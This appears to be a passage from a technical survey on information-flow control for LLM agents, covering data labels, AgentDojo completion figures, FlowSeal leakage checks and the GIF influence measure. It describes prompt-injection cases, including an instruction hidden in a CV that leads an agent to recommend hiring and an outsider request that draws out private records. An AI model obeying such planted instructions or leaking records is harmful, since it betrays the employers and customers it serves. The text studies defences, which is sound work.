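A label on the weights applies to everything the model writes. "Thank you for your message" gets the same label as a customer's address, so the software would stop the agent from sending either to an outsider. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of over-labelling "taint explosion".

Broad labels can make an agent much less useful. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

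| Tasks | Basic agent, no label checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the basic agent without the checks, and never with them. Girrens and Wang found a similar drop in task completion for SPA, whose completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0% with label checks. Integrity checks caused most of the loss in both studies, so the figures show how much broad labels can reduce task completion, but not how much a confidentiality label on the weights would reduce it.

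FIDES does better than the basic agent on most tasks because it keeps sensitive or untrusted data out of the main model's prompt. For example, if an agent checks the inbox for meeting requests, a separate model without tools reads the emails and returns only "yes" or "no". The main model's prompt then contains one bit of untrusted information instead of whole emails. This technique can't lower the weights' label, because a model can't answer without using its weights.

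The objection is weaker if the label lists particular readers. Support staff who may read every ticket are unaffected, since the label restricts only what goes to other people. A staff member can also declassify a draft reply by approving it before it goes out. But reviewing drafts takes staff time, and the reviewer may not notice that a detail came from another customer's ticket.

Another way to narrow the label is to divide the weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained a separate module on each group of documents and used only the modules the current user was allowed to access. An answer then needs only the labels of the modules that produced it. Compared with a model trained only on public data, this improved predictions by 38% on text and by 44% to 62% on code, and added at most 1.9% to the running time. The software that picks the modules also has to ignore restricted data, because its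 choice could reveal something about that data.

### Measuring the flow

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes identifying which sources contributed to a model's answer as a problem that is still open. Two systems from 2026 try to improve on labelling everything.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which checks what an agent is about to send. It labels private records by their owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share. When necessary, a separate model call compares the outgoing text with the protected records, without access to the agent's conversation. In one attack, an outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent didn't recognize this as a request for private information. FlowSeal cut leakage in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across eight attacks, it allowed at most 3.3% leakage,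 and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

A check like this might catch an account number that came from the weights, if the ticket was still on file and the software compared every outgoing message with it. Shim and colleagues didn't test that. They also excluded prompt injection, so their results don't show whether FlowSeal would stop the attack on the router company.

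Štorek and colleagues measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. Their method, GIF, calculates how much the model's prediction of the next token would shift if the numbers representing a stretch of text changed slightly. The flow from that stretch is

½ × [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

where each λ measures how sensitive the prediction is to one kind of change, and τ sets the size of the changes. If the prediction doesn't react at all, every λ is zero and so is the flow. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and an AI agent recommends hiring them. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, while the employer's actual criteria contributed 27.

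They proved that, for very small changes, the measure underestimates the flow by at most a negligible amount. They also scored how well the measure separated runs in which the agent broke a rule from runs in which it didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 50 most influential tokens, it averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two sets of prompt injections, but only 0.75 on leaks of private data. These scores relied on the benchmarks' records of which tokens were malicious or private.

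GIF can also help a cheap model judge an agent's actions. When GIF highlighted the most influential passages, an 8-billion-parameter model detected prompt injections about as well as GPT-5.5 did with the full record, at less than 1/80 of the cost.

But GIF holds the weights fixed and measures only what comes from the prompt. In the router example, it could show that the forum message led to the page request, which might be enough to block the request, but it couldn't show that the account number came from a ticket.

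Measuring the flow from a ticket would mean asking how the answer would differ if the ticket had not been in the tuning data. Retraining the model without each ticket in turn would cost far too much. A cheaper possibility, which is a suggestion and not a tested method, is to compare the tuned model's probability for an answer with the base model's:

flow from the tuning data ≈ log₂(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the base model)

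If the tuned model gives a nine-digit account number a probability of 50% and the base model gives it one in a billion, the score is about 29 bits. A polite opening that is equally likely under both models scores zero, so the software could let it through. But if someone asks whether a customer is seriously ill, and tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 95%, the score is under one bit. A threshold low enough to catch that answer would also block many harmless sentences in the company's usual style.
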